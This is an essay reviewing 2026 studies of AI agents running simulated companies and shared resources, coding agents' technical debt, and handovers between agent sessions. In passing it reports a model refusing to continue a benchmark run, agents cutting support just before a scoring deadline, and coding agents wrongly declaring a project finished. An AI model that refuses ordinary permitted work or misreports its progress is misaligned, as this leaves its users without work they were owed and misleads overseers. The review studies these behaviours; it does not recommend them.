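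The startup runs are also each model's best of three attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts, and Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 each went bankrupt once. Sol reached the end only once, which is too few times to establish that it tends to wind a company down before the end.

In some runs, it may be unclear which model was acting as the agent. Chen and colleagues reported on the benchmark's project page in June that one of Fable 5's three runs had stopped because the model refused to continue. In the other two, Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place after a refusal. The paper's later results may come from different runs, and the paper doesn't mention the problem.

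### Did the agents mean to lose their customers?

A company with no customers on day 420 could be the result of a plan or of a failure to keep them. Chen and colleagues write that Sol "gradually winds the customer base down", which suggests a plan, but they quote nothing from Sol's notes to support it. The timing doesn't settle the question either. A customer who stayed from day 420 to the end would have made at least two more payments, but serving that customer would also have cost money, and Sol may have judged that the payments weren't worth it.

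There is more evidence about Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues describe its memos to itself as turning toward "harvesting" after its early growth, and it became more passive once it had built up cash reserves. Yet a program it wrote on day 231 seems to show a company in trouble. The program grouped customers by how long they had been subscribed and counted cancellations. Of about 16,000 customers whose bills came due in one week, roughly 13,700 had cancelled, as had everyone in one group of more than 10,000 newer customers.

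Opus 4.8 was forecasting how much its departing customers would pay before they left. It may have deliberately stopped investing and accepted the cancellations, or competitors may have overtaken it, and it then earned what it could from the customers it still had. The simulator produces the same cancellations in both cases. The description of its memos makes it likely that some of the decline was deliberate, but I wouldn't assume that it planned the whole collapse.

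The clearest sign of planning for the last day comes from Fable 5, the model that kept its customers. On day 469, when the company had about 7,000 customers and $12,587,222 in the bank, the model wrote a cash forecast for the remaining weeks. In the forecast, weekly spending on operations, which pays for reliability and customer support, falls from $35,000 to $28,000, then $14,000, and finally $7,000 in the last week. An agent that expected to run NovaMind for another year would have little reason to cut this spending by 80% in a month.

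Those customers were also not worth much by then. In its central forecast, Fable 5 assumed that 15% of customers would leave at each billing date and that the coming week would bring in only about $8,500 more than it cost. The company finished with $12,630,078, so all the business it did in its last month added about $43,000, or a third of one percent.

Keeping its customers through that month made almost no difference to Fable 5's score. A successor would probably rather inherit 7,000 customers than none, but would also have to pay for the support that Fable 5 planned to cut, and to win back customers who were leaving at 15% a month. So keeping customers to the end is a fairly weak sign of good stewardship in this case.

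A simple script that did not plan for the end did better than every model. It fixed its prices, chose one group of customers, and spent about $7,000 a day on product development and advertising as long as it had more than $100,000 in cash. It finished with $15.8 million. Stopping that spending for the last 30 days would have saved at most about $209,000, or 1.3% of its final cash.

The script had two advantages over the agents. Chen and colleagues chose it from 24 versions after trying them all in the same simulated world, and it used the simulator's own figures for which advertising channel worked best, while the agents had to discover this themselves. Still, its result shows that the last month mattered little, and most of the difference between good and bad runs came from how the agent managed the previous 400 days.

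Most models managed the simulated firms badly. GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. Four models went bankrupt in every run. Chen and colleagues also shortened the game to 50 days, which should suit an agent that is good at quick results and poor at long plans, but none of the models they tried in this version finished with more cash than it started with. If short-sightedness were the main problem, the shorter game should have helped more.

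### The last withdrawal from a shared store

Administrators can run down shared resources as well as firms. When several administrators share a resource that recovers slowly, such as a fishery, each has less reason to limit its use in the final season.

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, had groups of four agents draw materials from a shared store over eight periods. Each agent could request up to 36 units a period. The store started with 200 units and could hold 300. After each period it regained 20% of its empty space if the four agents had taken less than half the stock, and 10% otherwise. For instance, if each agent took 20 units in the first period, the store would fall to 120 and regain 36, but if each took 30, it would fall to 80 and regain only 22.

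Downes and colleagues tested three models, with 60 agents of each model in each version of the game. In one version, the materials went to the agent's region for that period and could not be saved. In another, they went into the agent's personal reserve, which started at 50 units and lost 20 every period. An agent whose reserve reached zero was permanently out of the game. The reserve would lose 160 units over the eight periods, so an agent had to take at least 13.75 units a period on average to survive them all. In a third version, agents were not told what happened to the materials.

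Without the reserve, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 increased their withdrawals by 17.7 units, from roughly 15 in the middle of the game to close to the maximum of 36 in the last period. With the reserve, the increase was only 6.0 units. For agents running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the increase was 9.2 units without the reserve and 0.6 with it, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Withdrawals by Amazon's Nova Pro instead fell over the course of the game without a reserve and rose slowly with one.

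The last-period jump resembles what people do in the final round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's study, by contrast, the related model Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than not even in the last round. Downes and colleagues describe Claude as following a cooperative script until the end of the game removed the reason to cooperate.

Their experiment has a serious flaw, which they point out. The agents had read a story about a shared resource, but no agent's withdrawals affected any other agent. The program granted every request in full, even when the store was empty. The store could never collapse either, because the refill rule put 30 units back whenever it reached zero.

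The jump shows that the agents held back for seven periods, apparently for the sake of a store they believed mattered, and largely stopped holding back when no periods remained. It isn't evidence that they harmed one another for gain. It also doesn't show that they would neglect a successor, because nobody was going to use the store after period eight. A person who had read the same story might well have done the same, and it would have been reasonable.

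It is less clear why the reserve reduced the jump. Downes and colleagues think the agents stayed careful because their survival was at stake up to the last period. But a unit in the reserve had no stated use after the game, whereas in the other version every unit went to the agent's region, so taking less at the end may have been the sensible response to a different payoff. The reserve also gave the agents arithmetic to do and a balance to watch, and only agents that had survived could make a last withdrawal. Any of these could have contributed. Downes and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn that their margins of error for it are too narrow.

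Many agents with a reserve took too little to survive, although taking more would have hurt nobody. By the end, 22% of the Claude agents, 25% of the Llama agents and 32% of the Nova agents had run out. The Nova agents asked for more as time went on, but often too late. The agents that ran out can't have been running down the shared store for their own benefit, since they took too little even to survive.

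After the last period, Downes and colleagues asked the surviving agents how much they would take if the others took various amounts. None answered like an agent that always takes the maximum. Claude's answers were moderate and hardly differed between versions, even though its agents had just taken close to the maximum in one of them. The questions covered responses to other agents' behaviour, not a final period, so they could easily miss an effect that appears only at the end.

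### Correct play, poor planning or a habit of running things down

Correct play for the stated score explains the most behavior with the fewest assumptions. Higher-scoring models did less work with delayed benefits near the end of the football game. Fable 5 planned to cut customer support when the startup had a month left. In both cases the agent knew that the game would stop and that the score gave little or no credit for anything after that, so an agent that kept spending heavily on the distant future would have misunderstood its job.

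Running down a simulated company like NovaMind hurts nobody, because the company and its customers cease to exist on day 500. None of these studies describes a successor who takes over the next day, so they can't show whether an agent cares about one. That limits how far the results apply to a real firm, where an agent that cut support in its last month would leave real customers waiting. If Skyfall judged its AI manager only on six months' revenue, the score would be similar to NovaMind's, but Skyfall's customers would still be there in the seventh month.

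Poor planning is at least as common in these results. It accounts for the bankruptcies, the late contract renewals and the agents that starved while the supply was full. Some agents failed even though they had worked out what to do and had an incentive to do it. In the football league with rival models, Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on good players. In year 19 it noted that the score discounted its reserves and that it should spend them on young players. It still finished with about 2.1 billion credits in idle cash.

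The claim that agents habitually deplete what they manage has the least support. Claude's last-period withdrawals are the most likely example, because holding back for one more period would not have lost the agents anything the game counted. But taking more didn't hurt anyone else either. A learned association could also produce the last-period increase without any reasoning about the future, as the study of "level-k" players suggested for another model in games with a fixed end.

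Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time in the same simulated company. One test would add the value of the customers on day 500 to the score. An agent that had been playing correctly for the original score would then keep its customers longer, while one with a habit of running things down would still let them go. Another test would leave the score as cash but tell the agent that a new manager will take over on day 501. The best strategy for the score would stay the same, so any extra care would have to come from concern for the successor or a guess about what the researchers wanted. Comparing the football club with the startup is only a crude version of the first test, because everything else changed along with the score.

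Newer models have overtaken most of the ones in these studies. On the Agents' Last Exam, a knowledge-work test reported in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 45.9%. By the time of the football study, Sonnet 5 had succeeded Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that made the large last-period withdrawals.

The newer models may well renew contracts earlier and go bankrupt less often. If the better players in the football game cut back late because they understood how they were scored, more capable models should also notice sooner when the future doesn't count toward their score. An owner who grades a model on year-end cash could then see fewer bankruptcies but more companies with no customers left.

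## Coding agents and the software they leave for the next task

After a coding agent finishes a task, another agent or a programmer may have to change the same files within days, whereas nobody takes over a simulated football club after its last season. Software also allows an experiment that would be impossible with a firm or a town. Because projects keep every past version of their code, a researcher can give the same task to two identical agents, starting one from code that an agent wrote and the other from code that people wrote for the same purpose, and count how often each succeeds.

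Such an experiment tests for technical debt, the future work that a software change creates while meeting the current requirement. For example, the duplicate-invoice check makes it harder to add refunds later.

### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 three-task sequences drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects. The tasks are mostly small bug fixes and new features. An agent does the three tasks in order, each on the code left by its earlier work. The second and third tasks are also run separately, starting from code with the developers' own solutions to the earlier tasks instead of the agent's. Both runs use the same model, instructions and tests. Every task starts in a fresh session, so only the code carries over, and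 the agent never sees the tests used to judge its work.

The researchers first replayed the developers' solutions in order and confirmed that the tests from earlier tasks kept passing, except a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if any other earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code must be the cause.

Five coding systems, each run on both GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer later tasks when they started from their own code, and all ten combinations of system and model showed a loss. Random differences between runs are unlikely to explain this. On the first task, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the runs that later used the agent's own code happened to do 1.8 points better. The loss also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

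The 5.6-point gap reflects only whether the new task works, but a maintainer also wants earlier features to keep working. When Pan and colleagues also required the tests from all earlier tasks to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. No combination completed all three tasks with everything working in more than 24% of its sequences.

Part of that larger gap follows from the definition of success in this table, which requires the new task and all earlier tests to pass. If the agent gets the first task wrong, the same failure counts against it on the second and third tasks unless the agent happens to repair it. The researchers therefore separated cases where the agent's code was already failing an earlier test from those where it was not.

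| State of the agent's own code when the task began | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from its own code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already failing an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passing all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passing, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

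Agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited. These failures also hindered new work. When agents inherited them, they solved 7.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks, even when the earlier tests didn't count. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed every test. The last row leaves out 10 cases in which the agent's earlier change had already solved the next task, and 18 that the researchers couldn't check. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so a large disadvantage is unlikely.

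Most of the debt in SWE-Maintain was therefore work that the agent had broken or never finished. The result is weaker evidence about code that works but is badly designed. The cases with clean code were easier, as the developers' column shows. Poor design also had little chance to cause trouble, because the agent had made only one or two changes by then, in projects with a median of 1,744 lines, and the developers' version of such a change typically touched 17 lines.

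The paper's main example comes from unidiff, a library that reads patches, which are files that record changes to code. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. The developers wrapped the text so that the library could read it like an open file. The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead split the text into lines, which removed the line-break characters, and its code failed the hidden tests. The second task was to let the library's main class accept text directly. The agent wrapped the text correctly and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it reused the line-splitting method it found there and failed for the same reason.

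Another case is closer to the billing ticket. A program that reads schedules had to run under Python 3, which no longer recognises some names that older programs use. The developers defined replacements once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. The third task included later code from the developers that used the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version, in code unrelated to the request. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the developers wrote that later code while working from their own version. Someone extending the agent's version would have hit the error immediately and could have fixed it then.

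### When all the inherited code works

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an experiment in which the inherited code always passes its tests. They took real issues from four existing benchmarks and emptied the functions involved, leaving only their names and inputs. An agent then rewrote those functions from a description. They kept a rewrite only if it passed every test of the original behaviour and did not already solve the issue. An agent then tried to solve each issue twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the human originals.

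Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was in GLM 4.7's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long tasks from professional codebases, which fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Over all the tasks that the four models shared, the average loss was about 5.5 percentage points. It was smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points) and largest for refactoring (8.2 points), which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

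Each attempt ran only once, and some comparisons cover very few tasks. On the smallest benchmark, one task changes a model's score by more than six points. The evidence for the overall direction is stronger. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other, and in 64% of them it succeeded from the human code.

The clearest sign that a case would go wrong was a change in how the code handled bad input. Standard measures of the inherited code's complexity and length didn't predict it. For example, the human original might stop with an error when a value is missing, while the agent's rewrite carries on with an empty value. The existing tests pass either way, but the next change may depend on the difference. When a rewrite had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high. But a language model that reviewed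 the failures traced only about a fifth of them to such a change, so most remain unexplained.

One of the filters biases the results against the agents. Patel and colleagues discarded any rewrite that had already solved the later issue, although in those cases the agent's code was arguably better than the human original. They report keeping a large majority of the rewrites, which limits the bias.

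### Programs that agents write from nothing

In both of those experiments, people had designed most of the software. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write whole programs and then extend them. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that handles only Python at the first checkpoint, then adds JavaScript and C++ at the second, and Go, Rust and Java at the fifth. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python must rewrite much of that version later. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent makes every decision about its internal structure.

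None of the 15 models solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of checkpoints.

The researchers also measured how far complexity had collected in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They give each function *f* a weight,

$$\text{mass}(f)=\text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and five functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67.

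Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 human-run Python projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human projects. In one command-line program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly by writing nearly identical blocks for each of seven options. Wasteful or duplicated lines made up 44% of the agents' code, compared with 19% of the code in the human projects.

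Newer models have improved more on repetition than on structure. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passes the largest share of checkpoints, at 16.3%. Wasteful or duplicated code makes up 16% of its output, less than in the average human project. But its structural erosion score of 0.56 is slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 0.49. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion score improves from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at very high effort.

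The comparison with human projects is rough, because a checkpoint can change a third or more of a small program, while a typical commit (a saved change) alters very little of a large one. Orlanski and colleagues also did not give an agent a well-organised version of the same program halfway through, so agents may fail more often at later checkpoints because the earlier code is poor or because there is more to get right.

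### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | What the agent had written | Did it pass its tests? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | One or two small changes to a human project | In about a third of cases | 5.6 points fewer later tasks solved, but no clear loss where earlier tests passed |
| Patel and colleagues | The functions that the later task depends on | Always | About 5.5 points fewer later tasks solved |
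| Orlanski and colleagues | The whole program | Usually not all of them | Erosion rose in 77% of runs |

The average losses in the first two rows are almost identical, but the explanations conflict. SWE-Maintain attributes the loss to failing tests, but Patel and colleagues found a similar loss with no failing tests.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. When only the new task is counted, SWE-Maintain's estimate for clean code is a loss of 1.1 points, with an interval from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 1.6. The 4.1-point loss that Patel and colleagues found on bug fixes is just outside that range. The tasks also differed. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were unrelated to the earlier ones, so for those it hardly mattered who had written the earlier code. In the other experiment, the agent always had to work on the functions in question. That experiment also used larger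 projects, where the biggest losses occurred, and older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both results would make sense if agent code that works is a slightly worse base for deep changes to it but makes little difference to changes elsewhere.

A high erosion score on SlopCodeBench is weak evidence that the next agent will struggle, because the other two studies found that complexity in the inherited code didn't predict failure on the next task. But those studies followed the code for only one or two further tasks. A function that is awkward at 100 lines may become unmanageable after another thirty changes, and none of these experiments runs that long.

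### What happened in projects that adopted agents

Real projects run for longer, but nobody can replay them with a different history. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each project's adoption from the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

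Growing projects become more complex with or without AI, so some of the changes after a project adopts Cursor would have happened anyway. Busy, fast-growing projects may also be more likely to adopt it, so adopters may have differed from other projects from the start. To account for both problems, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They matched the adopters with 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor, and compared how much each group changed.

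Suppose that average complexity rises from 1,000 to 1,500 in projects that adopt Cursor, and from 800 to 900 in the matched projects, which is growth by a factor of 1.125. If the adopters would have grown at the same rate without Cursor, they would have reached 1,125, and Cursor raised their complexity by a third (1,500/1,125). This calculation works even though the adopters started out more complex, but it requires that both groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the groups followed the same trend before adoption, and in this study they did.

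In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The extra speed was gone after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely problems rose by 30%, code complexity rose by 41.6%, and both stayed up.

More code brings more warnings and more complexity even if every line is as good as before. To separate the effect of size from any change in quality, He and colleagues used a second model of how size, speed and quality change together from month to month. The size of the codebase accounted for most of the increase in warnings and complexity. After adjusting for size, they found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. (Their discussion section gives 25%, which doesn't match their estimates.) By this estimate, Cursor mainly produced more code, which was somewhat more complicated than it needed to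 be.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared 74 Java projects that adopted agentic tools with 77 that didn't, counting "architectural smells", such as groups of packages that all depend on one another. Code grew by 12.8% while the number of smells barely changed, so the 6.7% fall in smells per thousand lines came from the added code rather than from better structure. The data cover six months after adoption, which may be too short for structural problems to appear.

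Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that submit complete changes for approval. Lines added rose by 77% in 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use, but 117 projects that already used such editors showed no clear gain in speed. Across the two groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, later found that complexity rose about half as much in agent-first projects that kept written instructions for AI tools.

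Code complexity in the 117 projects rose by 43%, although they added no more lines than expected. However, it had already diverged from that of the matched projects two months before the projects began using agents. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning. Something other than the agents may therefore have been raising complexity, so these figures are weaker evidence than those for Cursor.

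In real projects, the successor is usually a person. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people make 87.7% of the later changes to code that agents wrote. According to *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), agents do only about 17% of the upkeep on files they created, and most of that upkeep adds features. The first study found no evidence that agent code needs more bug fixes. Neither study measures how long people take to understand the code before changing it. SWE-Maintain and the experiment with rewritten functions don't measure this either, because their successors were agents.

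### How doubled output can cancel itself

Even a modest amount of extra upkeep can matter if agents write code much faster than people. The software consultant James Shore works through an extreme case in *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*. He assumes each month of coding creates 10 days of upkeep over the next year and 5 days in every year after. After three years, a team spends a little over half its time on upkeep. It then adopts an agent that doubles its output, but each piece of the new code takes twice as long to maintain.

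Suppose the team has 20 working days a month and spends 11 on upkeep and 9 on new code. Nine days of ordinary coding would add 0.375 of a day to each month's upkeep for the next year (9/20 of 10 days, spread over 12 months). With the agent, the team writes twice as much code and each line needs twice the upkeep, so those nine days add four times as much, or 1.5 days a month. The next month, upkeep takes 12.5 days and leaves 7.5 for new code.

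| Month with the agent | Days left for new code | Output, in days of work at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 8.7 |

By the fifth month, the team produces less than the 9 days' worth it managed without the agent. This simplified version ignores the falling upkeep of older code, but the gain also lasts about five months in Shore's full spreadsheet, which accounts for that decline. If the agent's code takes no more work to maintain than anyone else's, the gain lasts 19 months. To keep the gain, the team needs code that takes half as much work to maintain. If the team gives up the agent, it loses the extra speed immediately but still has to maintain the extra code.

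The upkeep figures come from an imagined survey of programmers, and Shore invites readers to change them. The main calculation also assumes that the agent speeds up writing new code but not upkeep. If it halved the time needed for both, a team that produced twice as much code, and whose code needed the usual amount of upkeep, would stay permanently ahead.

There is also little evidence that agent code takes twice as much work to maintain. On SWE-Maintain tasks that agents completed from both starting points, they used about 3% more tokens when working on their own code, though this excludes tasks they failed from either one. The short-lived speed gain from Cursor resembles Shore's curve but probably has another cause. Hao He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the extra speed, and it rose far less than that. They suspect that many developers became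 frustrated with the tool and used it less.

Anyone who scored the agent over less than five months would miss the reversal entirely. A manager who judged it after its first month would see output double.

### A short scoring horizon or ordinary mistakes?

Typical training rewards would explain at least some neglect of the next task. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, rewarded a coding model for the share of the new task's checks that it passed, and cut the reward to zero if it broke any test of existing behaviour. Such a reward penalises damage that current tests can detect, but gives no credit for code structure that would make the next feature easier to add.

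If this kind of reward shaped the agents in these studies, they should be able to write better-organised code than they normally do. SlopCodeBench offers some evidence that they can, though not well enough to keep a growing program in order. When GPT-5.5 was instructed to avoid clutter and needless complexity, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also passed fewer checkpoints (9.2% instead of 14.8%). Across models, the code generally started out better with such instructions but then deteriorated at much the same rate.

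The failures in SWE-Maintain look much more like mistakes. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. The agent in the unidiff example failed the task it was working on, so a grader who checked only that night's work would have marked it down.

Knowing later requirements in advance doesn't seem to be enough either. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same software projects, with the requirements presented in different ways. The models completed 40.3% of the projects when they received every requirement at the start and so could plan for all of them, compared with 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages. If neglect of later requirements were the main problem, one would expect the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because working in stages also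 gives an agent more turns to find its errors.

When the models were also given reports of what had gone wrong, they completed 64.1%. Yet only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first were fully working after two attempts at correction, and 11.4% of behaviour that had been working failed a later check. These agents kept a record of their whole conversation and were explicitly told to repair the fault. The agents in SWE-Maintain had neither the record nor the instructions. The missing record may partly explain why they left old failures alone, but Feng and colleagues show that agents often fail to repair faults even when they have a record and are asked to do so.

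Mistakes therefore account for most of the measured damage to later tasks. A short scoring horizon is still a plausible cause of subtler damage, such as the narrow fix to the scheduling program or the main function that grew to 240 lines. The existing studies can't show whether it is, because none of them varies the agent's goal.

An experiment could train two copies of the same model on sequences of tasks like those in SWE-Maintain. One copy would earn reward only for the current task, while the other would also earn reward when a different agent succeeded at the next one. Both would need the same amount of training and the same time per task, since extra effort alone might produce better code. Researchers would compare only code that passed all its tests. If the second copy was no better at its own tasks but its successors did better, the shorter scoring horizon caused the first copy to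 leave code that was harder to build on. If the second copy's successors did no better, the likelier cause of their difficulties would be a lack of skill that this reward couldn't supply.

A simpler experiment would leave the training alone and change one sentence in the instructions. Some agents would be told that the code will be thrown away tonight, and others that another agent will extend it tomorrow. If the second group wrote better code with the same success on the first task, the agents must already have had the skill and been adjusting their care to how long they expected the code to be used. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the agents might keep a habit from training despite the new instruction.

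Either version would have to be large. SWE-Maintain's 619 clean cases left an uncertainty of about ±3.3 points. Halving that would take about four times as many cases, or roughly 2,500 in which one agent hands working code to the next.

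## Handing work from one agent to the next

Suppose a company fully solves the reward problem by scoring the agent that maintains its billing program on how the program runs over the next ten years, and the agent writes careful code. A new agent takes over on Monday and finds that the program blocks a second invoice to the same customer for the same amount on the same day. This looks like a bug, since customers sometimes order the same thing twice. The new agent removes the rule, and by evening customers are receiving duplicate invoices again.

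Neither agent neglected the future. The first knew that the order records were unreliable and that the rule was a stopgap until someone repaired them, but that knowledge was lost when its session ended. A better reward gives an agent a motive to pass on such knowledge, but the agent still has to work out what its successor will need, and the successor has to find the notes and act on them.

### What a handover has to carry

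The successor can learn some of what it needs by reading the code and running the tests, but it can learn the rest only if someone wrote it down.

| What the successor needs | Example | Could it find this in the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Current state, including known faults | 23 of 40 files use the repaired order records | Mostly |
| Unfinished work and promises | A customer expects a refund by Friday | Only if the agent recorded the promise |
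| Reasons for past choices | The rule compares amounts because order numbers are unreliable | Rarely |
| What would reverse those choices | Remove the rule once order numbers have been reliable for 30 days | Almost never |
| Recurring jobs and their owners | Someone must renew the security certificate each September | Automatic jobs, yes; jobs done by hand, no |

When handing over work, people often leave out the conditions for reversing a choice. Without them, a successor may keep the duplicate rule for years after the repair or remove it too soon.

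Recurring jobs are easy to lose because nothing is wrong on the day of the handover. For example, a website's security certificate, which proves to customers' browsers that they have reached the right site, expires on a fixed date. If the old agent always renewed it by hand and nobody takes over the job, the site will work normally until that date. Similarly, an automatic nightly job that calls a particular AI model will stop working on the day the developer retires that model.

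The departing agent may not know about every job. An agent that stays for three months has a one in four chance of encountering a job that comes up once a year. The list of jobs to hand over should start from the company's calendar, the automatic schedule and the past year's logs. Each job needs a named owner, who may be a person.

### Notes in simulated firms

The football game FM-Bench tests this kind of handover hundreds of times in each run, because every decision stop starts a new conversation. At each stop, the game shows the agent its league position, cash, injuries, pending offers and last ten actions, and the agent can look up any past result or transfer. The agent therefore only needs its notebook to record its intentions, such as why it bought a player or when it means to sell him.

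Wang and colleagues scored how similar each notebook's wording was from one season's end to the next, from 0 (a complete rewrite) to 1 (no change). They describe agents failing by changing their notebooks too little or too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.91 because it kept adding entries, until its current situation was buried under old entries. Claude Sonnet 5 (0.20) and Qwen3.7-Max (0.23) rewrote so much every season that no plan lasted long enough to be useful. The winner, Claude Fable 5 (0.39), kept a stable outline of its strategy and rewrote the details each season.

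The evidence that either habit loses points is weak. Sol still came fourth of 15, while Claude Haiku 4.5, whose 0.31 was the median, came last. Wang and colleagues chose the best range after seeing the results, and they have not tested taking the notebook away or putting a different plan in it. Inaccurate notes don't explain the poor results. An AI auditor read every model's entries from the first seven years of the league with rival models and found no invented players or finances.

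*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' notes in a game where forgetting loses them money. Twelve models each ran a startup for one simulated year, three times. On every turn, an agent saw only its last 20 turns and its scratchpad. About a third of the clients were traps. Once an agent accepted a job from one of them, the work at least tripled and the deadline became almost impossible to meet. An agent that missed a deadline received no payment and lost a further 35% of the job's price. If it didn't record the client's name, it could easily accept another job from the same client months later.

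Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, according to He, Jain and colleagues. Their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.66 between how often a model wrote notes and how much money it finished with. The three models that averaged over $1 million wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, and eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one. However, a more capable model might both write more notes and run a better company, so the correlation doesn't show that notes caused the success.

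A good note can achieve little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes almost as often as the best model but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it worked out a correct formula for whether a job was feasible and wrote itself a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn, it accepted four jobs without inspecting any. It also stopped updating its notes, which still showed $152,000 in cash when the company was $3,000 in debt.

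Grok 4.20 had accurate notes about its problems but didn't act on them. With six days of money left, it took a job from a client for whom it had never completed one successfully. It also accepted a job in March and left it unfinished and uncancelled for 81 days, until the company went bankrupt. Although that job was never handed to anyone else, nobody was effectively responsible for it.

Showing agents more of their raw history was a poor substitute for good notes. When He, Jain and colleagues raised the limit on this history from 20 turns to as many as 50, three of the four models did best at 30 and much worse beyond that. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best at 20.

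### Handovers between coding sessions

Anthropic ran into similar problems when it had Claude Opus 4.5 build a web application over many sessions. The agent would try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, the agent would find half-built, undocumented code and have to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that many features already worked and declare the job finished.

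In the first session of Anthropic's remedy, an agent writes a startup script, a progress log and a list of features. For a copy of Claude's own website, the list had over 200 entries, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent makes a small amount of progress, updates the records and leaves the code tidy enough for another developer to start a new feature immediately. The list makes it harder for the agent to stop too early, because unbuilt features are still marked as failing.

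Some of these arrangements became unnecessary as the models improved. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked Sonnet 4.5's habit of rushing as its context filled up, so in a later project Anthropic let it work in one continuous session while software summarised the older parts of the conversation. Avoiding a handover is better than improving one, but the owner of a program that runs for ten years can't avoid them all. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and its account doesn't measure how much each part of the handover helped.

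### Instruction files in real projects

Many software projects store standing instructions for AI agents in a file next to the code. The file typically lists coding conventions, checks to run before finishing, and things an agent must never do. Every new session can read it, so it works as a permanent but partial handover.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied whether projects with such files lose less code quality after adopting agents. They built a program that looks for files written for any of 12 AI coding tools, and its ratings matched human ones for 34 of 35 projects. They then divided the open-source projects from the study by Agarwal, He and Vasilescu into 236 without such files and 273 with them. For each group, they repeated the original study's comparison with matched projects that hadn't adopted agents. Their main comparison covers projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use.

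Code complexity rose by 53% in projects without instruction files and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings from code-scanning software rose by 24% and 14%, respectively. Lines added rose by 69% in projects with the files and by 48% in those without, so writing less code does not explain the smaller rise in complexity.

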